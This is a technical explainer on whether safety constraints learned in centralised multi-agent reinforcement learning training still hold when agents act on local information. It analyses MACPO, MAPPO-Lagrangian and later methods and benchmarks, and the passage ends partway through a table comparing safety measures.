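# Do safety constraints learned in centralised training hold when agents act on local information?

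## What changes between centralised training and decentralised execution

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, a vehicle or a robot) learns a decision rule by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, its reward, and it adjusts the rule to increase the total reward. This rule, called the agent's policy, gives an action for each situation, or a probability for every possible action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once, and their actions together determine what happens next. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) gives as typical cases a team of robots on a joint task, a fleet of automated cars in a city and a set of traffic-light controllers. All of these have safety requirements as well as a task to perform.

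Developers often train teams of agents with information pooled from every member, then have each agent act on what it can observe itself. Whether a safety limit that held during training still holds during execution depends on what differs between the two.

The agents in these systems rarely see everything that matters to their choices, a condition known as partial observability. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual model for a cooperative team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step the world is in a state $s$ that no agent sees directly. Each agent $i$ receives its own observation $o_i$ and picks an action $a_i$ at the same time as the others. The team receives one shared reward, and the state changes with a probability that depends on the old state and all the actions. Because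 a single observation may be ambiguous, an agent does better to act on its history $h_i$, the record of its observations and actions so far. Its policy is then $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which does not take any other agent's history as input.

### Training on pooled information

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) has a separate training phase, in which the learning algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts on its own information. CTDE is the most common approach and lies between two others. In one, a single controller collects every observation and issues every action, both during training and afterwards. This requires fast, reliable communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the other, each agent learns alone from its own data.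 Amato traces CTDE to planning research and, before that, to the team decision theory of the 1950s. He also says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it.

Many CTDE methods consist of actors and a centralised critic. An actor is one agent's policy. The critic is a learned estimate of future reward, or of future cost, that takes the whole team's information as input: $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, where the bold letters stand for all the histories and all the actions together. In the basic version that Amato describes, training repeats four steps:

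1. Each agent draws an action from its own policy, given its own history.
2. The environment returns the team's reward and a new observation for each agent.
3. The algorithm compares the critic's estimate for this step with the reward just received plus the critic's estimate for the next step, and uses the difference to correct the critic.
4. The algorithm changes each actor so that actions with a high estimated value become more probable.

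When training ends, the developer keeps the actors and discards the critic. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm on which several safety methods build, follows this pattern and limits how far a policy can move in one update. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a critic may use central information as long as the policies do not rely on it.

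Value factorisation, another family of CTDE methods, trains one value function per agent and a rule for combining them into a team value, without separate actors. At execution, the agents don't use the combining rule, and each takes the action with the highest value under its own function.

The literature uses "decentralised" inconsistently. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, use it only for agents that decide from their own sensors without communicating, and call agents that also receive messages from others "distributed". They note that the field has no consensus on the two terms, and cite work that applies "fully decentralized" to agents exchanging messages over a network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses CTDE for both cases, because its definition allows an agent at execution to use its local observation "and possibly allowed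 communication". The difference matters for safety because a policy that avoids collisions using positions broadcast by its neighbours needs a working radio, while one that relies on its own sensors does not. Below, a local observation means what one agent can sense, plus any messages the setting allows it to receive.

### Constraints as expected costs

Safety enters the model as a second number alongside the reward. A cost records unsafe events, for instance 1 for a step with a collision and 0 for any other step, and a budget fixes how much cost is acceptable. A constrained Markov game is a multi-agent decision problem with such costs and budgets. For a team that shares one reward, the task is to find the joint policy $\pi$ that solves

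$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} c_j(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \le d_j \;\text{ for every } j.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c_j$ is the $j$-th cost and $d_j$ is its budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later events count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over everything that can happen when the agents follow $\pi$.

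A budget can belong to one agent or to the whole team. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) point out that most earlier work gave each agent its own costs, which depend on the state and that agent's action. They argue for team costs, which depend on the joint action, because a collision between two agents can make the whole team fail. Khan and Subramanian formulate the constrained problem for agents with partial information and make explicit the restriction that each agent randomises independently of the others. Two agents therefore cannot use a single coin toss to decide which of them goes unless both observe it.

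To handle the inequality, algorithms usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to $\lambda$ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. They raise $\lambda$ while the team is over budget and lower it towards zero once the team is under. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, explain why the best policy under such a constraint may have to be random. Each fixed choice of actions may either exceed the budget or leave part of it unused, while a mixture can meet it exactly.

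The inequality above is an average constraint, so it permits violations. A team with a budget of 0.01 collisions per run complies if it collides once in every hundred runs. Discounting further weakens the link between the budget and the actual number of collisions, since a late collision uses up less of the budget than an early one. A hard constraint requires every visited state to be safe. Garg and colleagues define it through a set of safe states that a system must never leave if it starts inside. Some hazards require a hard constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, which can ruin the hardware if exceeded once. They also note that hard constraints are difficult to learn, and that designers often enforce them with a safety filter, a component that corrects a policy's proposed action before the agent carries it out.

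Some hard constraints are much more difficult to satisfy with local information than others. A robot can check from its own position whether it is clear of a wall, but it also needs the other robot's position to check whether the two are clear of each other. Garg and colleagues therefore classify collisions between agents as a global property, which requires the joint state. An agent that cannot sense its neighbour cannot directly check such a constraint when it acts.

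### Two drivers at a blind junction

A small example shows how far pooled training can help with a hazard of that kind. Two roads meet at a blind junction. In each round, a vehicle arrives on each road independently with probability 1/2, and each driver sees only its own arrival. On arrival, a driver enters the junction with probability $p$ and otherwise waits for the round to end. If both enter, they collide. Both drivers run the same policy, which is common because many methods train one network on every agent's data.

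Each driver arrives and enters with probability $\tfrac12 p$, so the probability of a collision is

$$\tfrac12 p \times \tfrac12 p = 0.25\,p^2.$$

Suppose a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per round. Then $0.25p^2 \le 0.01$, so $p \le 0.2$. If each entry earns a reward of 1, the team does best at the limit, $p = 0.2$. It then averages one collision per hundred rounds, which exactly meets its average constraint. A hard constraint would force this shared policy to $p = 0$. To get any traffic through, the drivers would need an advance agreement about which of them may go, which shields for separate agents can supply.

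Suppose the team now has a perfect centralised critic for the cost. The critic sees both roads and both actions, so it assigns 1 when both cars have arrived and both enter, and 0 otherwise. But the driver's policy observes only the driver's own arrival, so the policy update averages the critic's values over everything the driver cannot see. The other car is there half the time and enters with probability 0.2 when it is, so the average cost of entering is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. The true risk is 0.2 if the other car is present and 0 if it is not. More training cannot teach the policy to distinguish these two cases, because it receives no information about the other car.

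A controller that saw both roads at execution would send a lone car through at once and, if there were two cars, hold one back. It would get a car through in three out of four rounds with no collisions, while the two blind drivers average 0.2 entries per round.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove the general form of this averaging in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The value of an action given one agent's history equals the average of the centralised value over the other agents' histories and actions. A centralised critic and separate critics that each use one agent's own information therefore push the policies in the same direction on average, but the centralised critic's signal varies at least as much from sample to sample as theirs. At the junction, the centralised critic gives a driver who enters a penalty of 1 one time in ten and 0 the other nine,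 while a critic with only the driver's own view would give 0.1 every time.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the point with a guessing game similar to the junction example. Two agents each see a random bit, and the team earns 10 if each agent's action matches the bit the *other* one saw, loses 10 if neither does, and gets 0 otherwise. A critic that receives both bits can predict every outcome. In 40 training runs per method, it still could not lead the agents to the winning actions, because neither agent could tell which action that was. Their proofs assume critics that have already learned the exact values. They call this assumption unrealistic, and in practice one type of critic may be easier to learn than another. This caveat doesn't affect the blind driver example, because the critic there is already perfect.

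### Removing the critic

A team trained with a critic that sees everything does not necessarily become less safe when the critic is removed, because the agents already act on local histories in the first of the four training steps above. The critic influences how their policies change between updates but never chooses an action. Amato also notes that the critic, although it uses centralised information, estimates the value of the current decentralised policies, not what a central controller could achieve.

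The probability of any particular course of events makes this exact. Write $\tau$ for a complete run, $b_0$ for the distribution of starting states and $P$ for the environment's response to the joint action. Then

$$\Pr(\tau) = b_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\Big[\prod_{i}\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})\Big]\,P(s_{t+1},\mathbf{o}_{t+1}\mid s_t,\mathbf{a}_t).$$

This expression does not include the critic. Lyu and colleagues note that the model of the environment and the agents' policies together fully determine how the system behaves. The expected cost is an average over runs, weighted by these probabilities. If the partners, the environment, the information each agent receives and the rule that turns a policy into an action all stay fixed, the same policies have the same expected cost in execution as in training. The two drivers with $p = 0.2$ collide in one round out of a hundred whether or not their training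 used a critic.

Estimation error remains, because an expected cost can't be observed directly. A developer who runs the finished policies 1,000 times and counts ten collisions has an estimate of 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.003, so the true rate could well be 0.005 or 0.015. Costs logged during training are less reliable because they come from earlier policies. The error also matters more for constrained training than for most measurements, because optimising for reward tends to push a policy up to its budget. Over a few hundred rounds, a driver who enters with probability 0.22 looks almost the same as one who enters with probability 0.2, but exceeds the collision budget by about a fifth.

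This result covers average constraints that the team met in training and does not make them any stronger. A team that collided in one in a hundred simulator runs should be expected to collide about as often during execution.

### What can differ at execution

Each of the conditions in the last argument can fail, and a constraint can also fail because the trained policies never met it.

- *Missing information.* The actors, or a safety filter around them, may have used information in training that is absent later. Suppose a filter at the junction sees both roads during training and holds one car back whenever both try to enter. The cost is then zero for every $p$, and the reward drives $p$ up to 1. Without the filter, the same drivers collide whenever both arrive, in one round out of four. A similar gap opens when developers train a central controller and then try to copy it into local policies.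 Amato warns that most centralised policies have no decentralised equivalent, because they let each agent's action depend on what the others have seen. Some methods also permit communication in training and reduce or remove it afterwards. In all these cases the safety record from training belongs to a different set of policies from the one that runs.

- *A changed action rule.* Value-factorisation methods take some random actions in training in order to explore, and afterwards always take the action with the highest value. Developers can do the same to a random policy by running only its most probable action. With $p = 0.2$ that action is to wait, so the drivers never collide and never move. Had the budget been 0.09, the drivers would have learned $p = 0.6$, and the most probable action would be to enter. The collision rate would rise from 0.09 to 0.25 with no change to the trained network.

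- *Approximation error.* Some algorithms come with a proof that each update keeps the expected cost within a bound, among them MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation). The proofs concern exact quantities, and Aydeniz and colleagues say plainly that in practice neural networks and simpler update rules replace the proved versions. Their own bound also assumes that the agents' observations carry enough information about the state. A further source of error is a critic that sees the true state but not the agents' histories. Amato shows that such a critic gives no credit for gathering information, because from its viewpoint there is nothing left to find out. A driver trained that way might never learn to edge forward and look. Errors of this kind are present in training too, so a careful test of the final local policies can reveal them, whereas the critic's own estimate of the cost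 may not.

- *Different partners.* The price of 0.1 for entering the junction contains the other driver's habit of entering one time in five. A driver with other habits makes that price wrong, and the first driver's policy has no term that would register the replacement.

- *Lost messages or members.* Let the first driver always enter and announce its arrival by radio, and let the second enter unless it hears an announcement. With a perfect radio they never collide. If the radio drops one message in ten, they collide in $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ of rounds, two and a half times the budget, because the second driver takes silence for an empty road. An agent that breaks down alters both the messages and the joint action. Garg and colleagues list communication delays and errors among the open problems for safe multi-robot control.

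- *Different physics or surroundings.* According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers typically assume that centralised training takes place in a simulator and execution in the actual environment. Brakes, sensor noise and traffic may all differ between the two, and the agents may have no way to notice. Suppose the two cars at the junction begin to arrive together, both in half of the rounds and neither in the other half. Each driver still arrives half the time and observes exactly what it observed before. The collision rate at $p = 0.2$ nonetheless doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02.

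## MACPO and a guarantee proved for training

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO, an algorithm that much of the later work on constrained learning for teams builds on or uses for comparison. It also introduced a simpler relative, MAPPO-Lagrangian, and a theorem that a team stays within its budgets at every update. Gu and colleagues had in mind a hazard much like the blind junction, in which two cars both decide to cross, each unaware of the other.

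MACPO combines two earlier methods. Constrained policy optimisation, designed for a single agent, searches near the current policy for one with higher reward and a predicted cost within the budget. HATRPO, designed for teams without constraints, updates the agents one after another so that the team's reward cannot fall.

The setting is a constrained Markov game in which each agent $i$ has its own costs $C^i_j(s, a^i)$ and budgets $c^i_j$. Each cost depends only on the state and that agent's action. Gu and colleagues justify this by arguing that an action's immediate effects are only local, though it may harm other agents later. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody else at once but disrupt traffic in a way that soon causes hazards. The theory uses policies of the form $\pi^i(a^i \mid s)$, so every agent can use the full state.

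### Updating one agent at a time

If all agents change their policies at once, each relying on what the others did before, separate improvements can add up to a worse result. Two drivers who both learn that the other usually waits may both start to enter. MACPO avoids this by updating the agents in sequence. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The algorithm runs the current joint policy $\pi$ and computes advantages. An advantage is the difference between the expected future reward (or cost) after a particular action and the policy's average in that state.
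2. It draws a random order of the agents.
3. The first agent chooses a new policy while all the others keep their old ones.
4. Each later agent chooses a new policy, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it.

For reward, this works because of an identity. The advantage of a joint action is the sum of one term per agent, where each term takes the actions of the earlier agents as given:

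$$A_\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{h=1}^{n} A_\pi^{i_h}\big(s, \mathbf{a}^{i_{1:h-1}}, a^{i_h}\big).$$

If every agent makes its own term non-negative on average, the sum is non-negative too.

The agents must judge a new policy using states that the old policy visited, because they have not run the new one yet. This estimate is reliable only while the two policies are similar. The algorithm therefore penalises the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them in any state, written $D^{\max}_{KL}$. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

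### The bound on cost

For safety, each agent computes a surrogate cost, a prediction of how its own cost would change under a new policy $\bar\pi^i$:

$$L^i_{j,\pi}(\bar\pi^i) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi,\; a^i \sim \bar\pi^i}\big[A^i_{j,\pi}(s, a^i)\big].$$

The states come from the old joint policy (their distribution is $\rho_\pi$) and the actions from the new one. Lemma 4.3 in the paper bounds the error of this prediction. If $J^i_j(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of agent $i$ under the old joint policy, then for the new one

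$$J^i_j(\bar\pi) \le J^i_j(\pi) + L^i_{j,\pi}(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i_j \sum_{h=1}^{n} D^{\max}_{KL}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h).$$

The last term accounts for how the whole team's policy changes alter which states occur. Its factor $\nu^i_j$ is the largest absolute value of the agent's cost advantage, multiplied by $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. An agent may adopt a new policy only if the right-hand side stays within the agent's budget. The new policy's divergence from the old one must also stay within a maximum, called the radius, which the algorithm calculates from how much of their budgets the other agents have left.

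Under Theorem 4.4, every joint policy $\pi_k$ in the resulting sequence satisfies $J^i_j(\pi_k) \le c^i_j$ for all agents and costs, and the reward objective never decreases, so $J(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J(\pi_k)$. The constraints limit average costs, so even the ideal algorithm allows some unsafe events.

The theorem requires the initial policies to satisfy the safety constraints. If any other agent is over budget, the first agent's radius is negative and no policy satisfies it. Once two agents have used exactly their full budgets, every agent's radius is zero and learning stops. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the reward will not fall.

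### Costs caused by other agents

The printed proof of Lemma 4.3 has a gap. It relies on a single-agent theorem that, when applied to a team, requires the advantage of the joint action. Gu and colleagues instead use the advantage of agent $i$'s own action, averaged over the other agents' actions under their *old* policies. This would be correct if the other agents' new policies did not affect the next state, but in most team problems they do.

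A small counterexample shows the gap. Agent 1 has only one action, and it incurs a cost of 1 in the next step whenever agent 2 blocks its lane. Agent 1's advantage is always zero because it has no other action to compare, so $L$ and $\nu$ are zero as well. The lemma then implies that agent 1's expected cost cannot rise, whatever agent 2 does. But if agent 2 goes from blocking the lane one time in ten to one time in two, agent 1's expected cost rises fivefold. This is the delayed effect that the red-light example describes.

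Smaller steps do not solve the problem, because when another agent changes its policy by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the cost can change in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the KL term shrinks with $\varepsilon^2$. A valid bound follows if the surrogate uses the advantage of the joint action. Each agent would then have to account for its effect on every agent's costs, which a centralised critic could help estimate during training. This would not require communication at execution.

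### From the theorem to execution

If the bound is repaired in this way, the theorem covers every policy in the sequence, including the last one, which the team will run. That policy's expected cost is the same in execution as in training, as long as nothing else changes.

Agents running the full-state policies literally would need to know everything about the team at execution, but the safety argument also covers policies that use only part of the state. If each agent has no memory and its observation is a fixed function of the current state, its policy is also a function of the state, so the same inequalities apply. Restricting the agents in this way can reduce their reward, as it does for the blind drivers, but it does not weaken the bound. The argument covers agents that remember past observations only if the definition of the state includes their memories.

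The cost advantages still have to be exact, and they depend on both the full state and the partners. A new partner changes the joint policy in a way that no radius has limited, and the bound gives almost no protection against this change. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Gu and colleagues list for their experiments, and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. If a driver who used to enter the junction with probability 0.2 now enters with probability 0.25, the divergence is about 0.007. The allowance in the bound is then 277, but if the cost never exceeds 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100.

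### What the program computes

The algorithm in the theorem is too expensive to run with neural networks, since it would have to check the divergence in every state. The program called MACPO therefore departs from it in several ways:

- It limits the average divergence over sampled states, where the theorem uses the maximum over all states.
- It drops the allowance for divergence from the cost constraint and requires only that the old cost plus the surrogate stay within the budget.
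- It replaces the reward and cost functions with straight-line approximations around the current policy, and the divergence with a quadratic one.
- It estimates the advantages with learned critics.

For the simulated running robots, the limit on the average divergence was 0.0065, nearly as large as the driver's change of habit above. Under the same assumptions, the theorem's allowance for a step of that size would be at least 257, so the constants in the proof cannot explain why the program keeps costs low.

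Because of the approximations, an update can go over budget. MACPO first shortens the step, keeping the same direction. If no shorter step gives an acceptable policy, it takes a recovery step that reduces the predicted cost and ignores the reward. MACPO needs this step because the program can leave the safe set, which the theorem rules out. The 2021 abstract nevertheless claims the guarantees for "our methods". The journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control* (2023), more cautiously presents both programs as approximations to the theoretical solution.

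Another difference is that, when agents share a cost, each agent checks its own surrogate against the cost of the old joint policy. If three agents share a cost that is 1 below its budget, each may use the whole margin, so together they can exceed the budget by about 2 before the next iteration corrects them.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the constrained search with the usual adjustable penalty. It subtracts the cost advantage, weighted by the multiplier $\lambda$, from the reward advantage and then applies the standard MAPPO update. This avoids the second-derivative calculations that make MACPO slow.

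Gu and colleagues call MACPO's constraints "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's "soft", referring to how strictly each algorithm's updates enforce the budget. Both algorithms' constraints apply to averages.

Penalty methods also have a theoretical weakness in teams. For a single agent, the right multiplier makes the best penalised value equal to the best value within the budget, a property called strong duality. Alatur, He and Ramponi (2023) show in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that strong duality fails in a class of multi-agent problems, and warn that methods relying on it are potentially unsafe in that class.

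The reason is that agents who act separately cannot coordinate their random choices. Suppose two agents each choose to go or wait. The team earns 2 if both go, 1 if both wait and 0 if they differ. Both going costs 1, and the budget is 0.5. Without a shared random signal, the best they can do within the budget is for each to go with probability 0.71, for an average reward of about 1.09. No multiplier leads to this policy. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best penalised choice is for both always to go, which costs twice the budget. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best choice is for both always to wait. At $\lambda = 1$ the two choices tie, and the penalised value is 1.5, compared with the 1.09 that separate agents can achieve within the budget.

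### The experiments and the multiplier rate

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents, using five random seeds per method. The budgets on the running tasks ranged from 0.2 to 10. Both methods began with unsafe policies, quickly brought the costs close to zero and kept them there. Three methods without constraints, MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO, produced many violations. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and neither earned more than HAPPO on any task.

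In the pseudocode, each agent's actor network takes its own observation $o^i$, while the critic for the reward takes the state. The agents exchange no messages. An appendix says that each agent in the robot-arm tasks observes part of the environment, such as positions and velocities. Neither the appendix for the running robots nor the instructions in the code repository *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* list the observations for the running tasks. An agent controlling one leg may therefore observe a little or nearly everything, so the low costs on the running tasks are weak evidence about agents with narrow local views.

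The costs in these tasks also differ from those in the theory, which depend only on the state and one agent's action. In the running tasks, the costs depend on where the robot's torso is after all the agents have acted. Every test used the team and simulator from training, so the results do not cover new partners or real machines. Gu and colleagues left physical tests for later.

Other results are less uniform. The repository includes a demonstration of MAPPO-Lagrangian labelled unsafe, on a many-legged robot in a winding corridor, next to a safe one of MACPO. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, ran both algorithms with three seeds and a cost budget of 25. On four running tasks, MAPPO-Lagrangian finished with mean costs between 1.1 and 2.2. MACPO stayed below 1.5 on three of them and finished at 25.3 on the fourth. On two navigation tasks with hazards, both algorithms finished with costs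 between 56 and 77, and every evaluated episode exceeded the budget. The safe starting policy that the theorem requires was therefore missing on those two tasks.

The constraint may also contribute less to MAPPO-Lagrangian's low costs than it seems to. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the algorithm Def-MARL, reports that MAPPO-Lagrangian's official code updates the multiplier $\lambda$ at a rate of $10^{-7}$. The initial value of $\lambda$ therefore largely decides the result. If an agent were 100 over budget at each of 10,000 updates, and each update raised $\lambda$ by the rate times the excess, $\lambda$ would grow by only 0.1. At a rate of $10^{-3}$, it would grow by 1,000.

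In the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, an initial multiplier of 1 generally gave good task performance but frequent violations, while 5 gave safer behaviour but poor task performance. A multiplier that hardly changes is in effect a fixed penalty, which may suit one task but not another and does not respond when the team exceeds its safety limit.

The published settings conflict. Gu and colleagues list a rate of $10^{-3}$ and a coefficient of 0.78, but their pseudocode resets the multiplier to zero for every agent in every iteration. Patel and Truong list an initial value of 0.78 and a rate of $10^{-5}$ for the version they ran. It is unclear which rate produced the original cost curves, so a developer relying on them would need to log $\lambda$ during training and check that it responds to violations.

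### Later methods and their need for messages

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, report that MACPO's updates often break the constraint and that its recovery steps can waste samples. Their method, MAFOCOPS, avoids second derivatives. It first calculates an ideal new policy without requiring that a neural network can represent it:

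$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(A^{\text{reward}} - \lambda A^{\text{cost}}\big)\Big).$$

Actions with a high reward advantage become more probable, and those with a high cost advantage become less probable. The constant $\beta$ controls how sharply the probabilities change. The method then trains the agent's network to resemble this ideal policy. It ignores sampled states where the network's policy already differs too much from the old policy.

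MAFOCOPS simplifies training and adds no messages at execution. Its policies, as formally defined, still take the full state as input, and each agent's costs depend on that agent's own action. Zhao and colleagues also take their worst-case bound from the analysis of MACPO, so the same question about costs caused by other agents applies here.

*Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces another successor, Scal-MAPPO-L, which keeps the sequential update but gives each agent a $\kappa$-hop policy that uses information only from agents at most $\kappa$ links away in a network of neighbours. The paper bounds the error from ignoring agents further away and claims to prove that the team can still meet its constraints and improve its reward. Whether the agents need to communicate depends on their sensors. A robot that can see its neighbours may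 need no messages when $\kappa = 1$, but when $\kappa = 2$ it also needs information about its neighbours' neighbours, which will often be out of sight.

Coordination graphs describe dependence between agents more directly. A link joins two agents whose actions affect each other, and the team's total reward or cost is a sum with one term per link. The junction would have one link, with a cost of 1 when both drivers enter. The agents can discard the graph after training if it is only used to train a critic. But if they use it to choose a joint action, they have to exchange messages along the links before each decision, so the constraint depends on those messages arriving.

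Co2PO makes communication part of the policy. The agents share a blackboard, a common memory that holds one current entry per agent. At every step, each agent estimates from its own observation the probability of a hazard in the near future. This predictor learns from training steps labelled hazardous if the agent's cost exceeds a threshold within the next few steps. When the predicted probability is high enough, the agent writes to the blackboard a summary of its state, a vector representing its intention, a signal for whether it will yield, and the probability itself. Every agent then retrieves up to three entries from others whose state summaries resemble its own, and chooses its action based on these and its own observation. Co2PO drops the centralised critics after training but keeps the blackboard, so it needs working communication at execution.

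On the four running tasks, Co2PO's best policies within the budget earned about 7% more reward than those of MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its mean final costs were higher, between 8.9 and 15.2, but below the budget of 25. Between 29% and 45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded the budget, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Patel and Truong do not say whether this share refers to the final policies or to all the policies they evaluated during training, but it is probably the latter. On one task the share was 42% and the mean final cost was 11.3. If the share referred to the final policies, the episodes over budget would contribute at least 10.5 to that mean, leaving at most 0.8 for all the others.

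Patel and Truong also trained a version without the blackboard. On the two running tasks they chose for this test, it earned about 7% less reward and stayed within the budget. Because these agents trained without messages from the start, the test does not show what happens when agents trained with a blackboard lose it. The policy receives zeros in place of the entries when no other agent has written anything. If the communication system treats a lost message as a missing entry, the policy receives the same zeros, and the agent cannot tell a failed link from a safe situation.

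## Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and the measurement of violations

The low costs that Gu and colleagues report for MACPO come from two benchmarks that they built themselves, each a fixed set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms. How much a benchmark's results show about execution depends on what counts as an agent or a violation, and on what changes between training and testing.

### Agents that share one body

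In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator, each agent controls part of a single robot. The Ant has four legs and eight joints, and in one version two agents control four joints each. The Ant runs along a corridor, and a step has a safety cost of 1 if its torso is within 1.8 metres of a wall or if it has toppled over. For the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the cost is 1 whenever the torso is within 9 metres of a moving obstacle. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite divides control of robot arms in the same way, with up to 14 agents controlling one joint each. In its lifting and stacking tasks, the cost is 1 for each step in which the gripper comes within 2 centimetres of the table.

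The agents share the torso or the gripper, so they incur these costs together. The tasks test whether the parts of a body coordinate. None resembles the blind junction, where the danger comes from a separate vehicle.

Gu and colleagues mention one application, modular robots that people can quickly reassemble for different tasks. Replacing one leg's controller with one from another training run would test this, but they report no such experiment. They also claim that Robosuite "can still work well" when communication is limited or joints break, but they report no test of that either.

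*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides similar robots among agents but limits their speed. Each step above the limit adds a cost of 1, and the budget is 25 per episode (one complete run of a task). Reward rises with speed, so it conflicts with the constraint. MAPPO, which ignores costs, averaged a cost of 981 per episode on one of these tasks. According to the suite's documentation page *Safe Multi-Agent*, the developers set speed limits for only eight ways of dividing the robots.

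Another task in the suite has two robot hands throw and catch an object, with a cost whenever certain joints of a forefinger leave their permitted range. The observation listed for each agent contains 398 numbers, including the joint positions and velocities of both hands. Each agent therefore observes nearly as much as a central controller would, so the task is a weak test of acting on local information.

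Safety-Gymnasium does include tasks with separate robots. In *MultiGoal*, two robots must each reach targets of their own colour. Each robot has simulated distance sensors with 16 readings for each kind of object: red targets, blue targets, hazard zones and vases. Positions and orientations are random in every episode, but the documentation gives only one distribution per difficulty level, so it provides no separate test conditions.

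The MultiGoal instructions require the robots to avoid each other, but the listed costs cover only hazards and vases, and none of the listed sensors detects the other robot. Unless the code adds something the documentation omits, the robots can collide without incurring a cost or sensing each other beforehand. Ji and colleagues report multi-agent results only for the speed-limit tasks.

### Constraints written in English

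LaMaSafe, a suite published in 2026, comes closer to the junction because its agents are separate robots or vehicles and collisions between them incur a cost. Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduced it to test agents that receive their safety rules as ordinary sentences. It has three environments:

- In LaMaSafe-Grid, agents collect balls on a grid. Entering a type of terrain that the current rule forbids costs 1, and so does coming within one cell of another agent.
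- In LaMaSafe-Goal, robots move to targets. They incur costs for touching forbidden objects and for coming within a metre of each other.
- In LaMaSafe-Highway, five learning cars share a motorway with five cars that do not learn. Breaking a rule taken from the UK Highway Code costs 1, and a collision costs 5.

Each agent receives a written description of its surroundings, such as the direction and distance of a hazard. Wang and colleagues also propose a training method, SMALL, which has to work out the cost from the text:

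1. A language model condenses the rule into one sentence.
2. A second model converts the sentence and the agent's written observation into vectors, and the program measures how similar they are.
3. A third model judges whether the observation violates the rule, giving $v=1$ if it does and $v=0$ if not.
4. The predicted cost is $v$ multiplied by a score that rises with the similarity.

SMALL then trains the agents with MAPPO or HAPPO and a penalty on the predicted cost. Wang and colleagues use the true costs only for evaluation. Training therefore does not penalise a violation that the third model fails to detect, and a team could keep its predicted costs within budget while its true costs exceed it.

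On an easy LaMaSafe-Goal task with two Ant robots, HAPPO alone had a mean cost of 22.4 and a reward of 12.5. With SMALL, the cost fell to 5.8 and the reward to 11.6. When Wang and colleagues replaced the vector representing the rule with random numbers, the cost rose to 34.5, which suggests that the content of the rule matters. The comparison methods received the rule as an input but were not penalised for breaking it, so the experiment does not show whether costs inferred from text work as well as costs written by hand. Testing that would require a comparison with a method such as MAPPO-Lagrangian.

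The printed reward formula for LaMaSafe-Goal also cannot produce a total above zero, but the reported rewards are positive, so the experiments must have used a different reward.

LaMaSafe can apply a new rule in each episode, but Wang and colleagues report no tests on rules excluded from policy training or with unfamiliar partners.

### Five measures of safety

Suppose a developer tests a team in $M$ runs. Let $C_m$ be the total cost of run $m$ and $d$ the budget. Five common measures are:

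- The mean episode cost, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m C_m$. Apart from discounting, this is the quantity that an average constraint limits.
- The share of runs over budget, meaning those with $C_m > d$.
- The safety rate. Per agent, it is the share of agents with no violation, averaged over runs. Per team, it is the share of runs in which no agent commits a violation.
- The worst violation, for example the largest $C_m$.
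- The feasible return, which counts reward only if the team meets its budget. A developer can apply this condition to the mean cost of all runs or to each run separately.

An invented example shows how much measures of violations can differ. Three teams each have a cost budget of 25. Team A incurs a cost of 20 in every run. Team B has no violations in 98 runs out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in each of the other two. Team C has no violations in 70 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 30. Teams A, B and C earn rewards of 50, 60 and 70 per run, respectively.

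| Measure | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Runs over budget | 0% | 2% | 30% |
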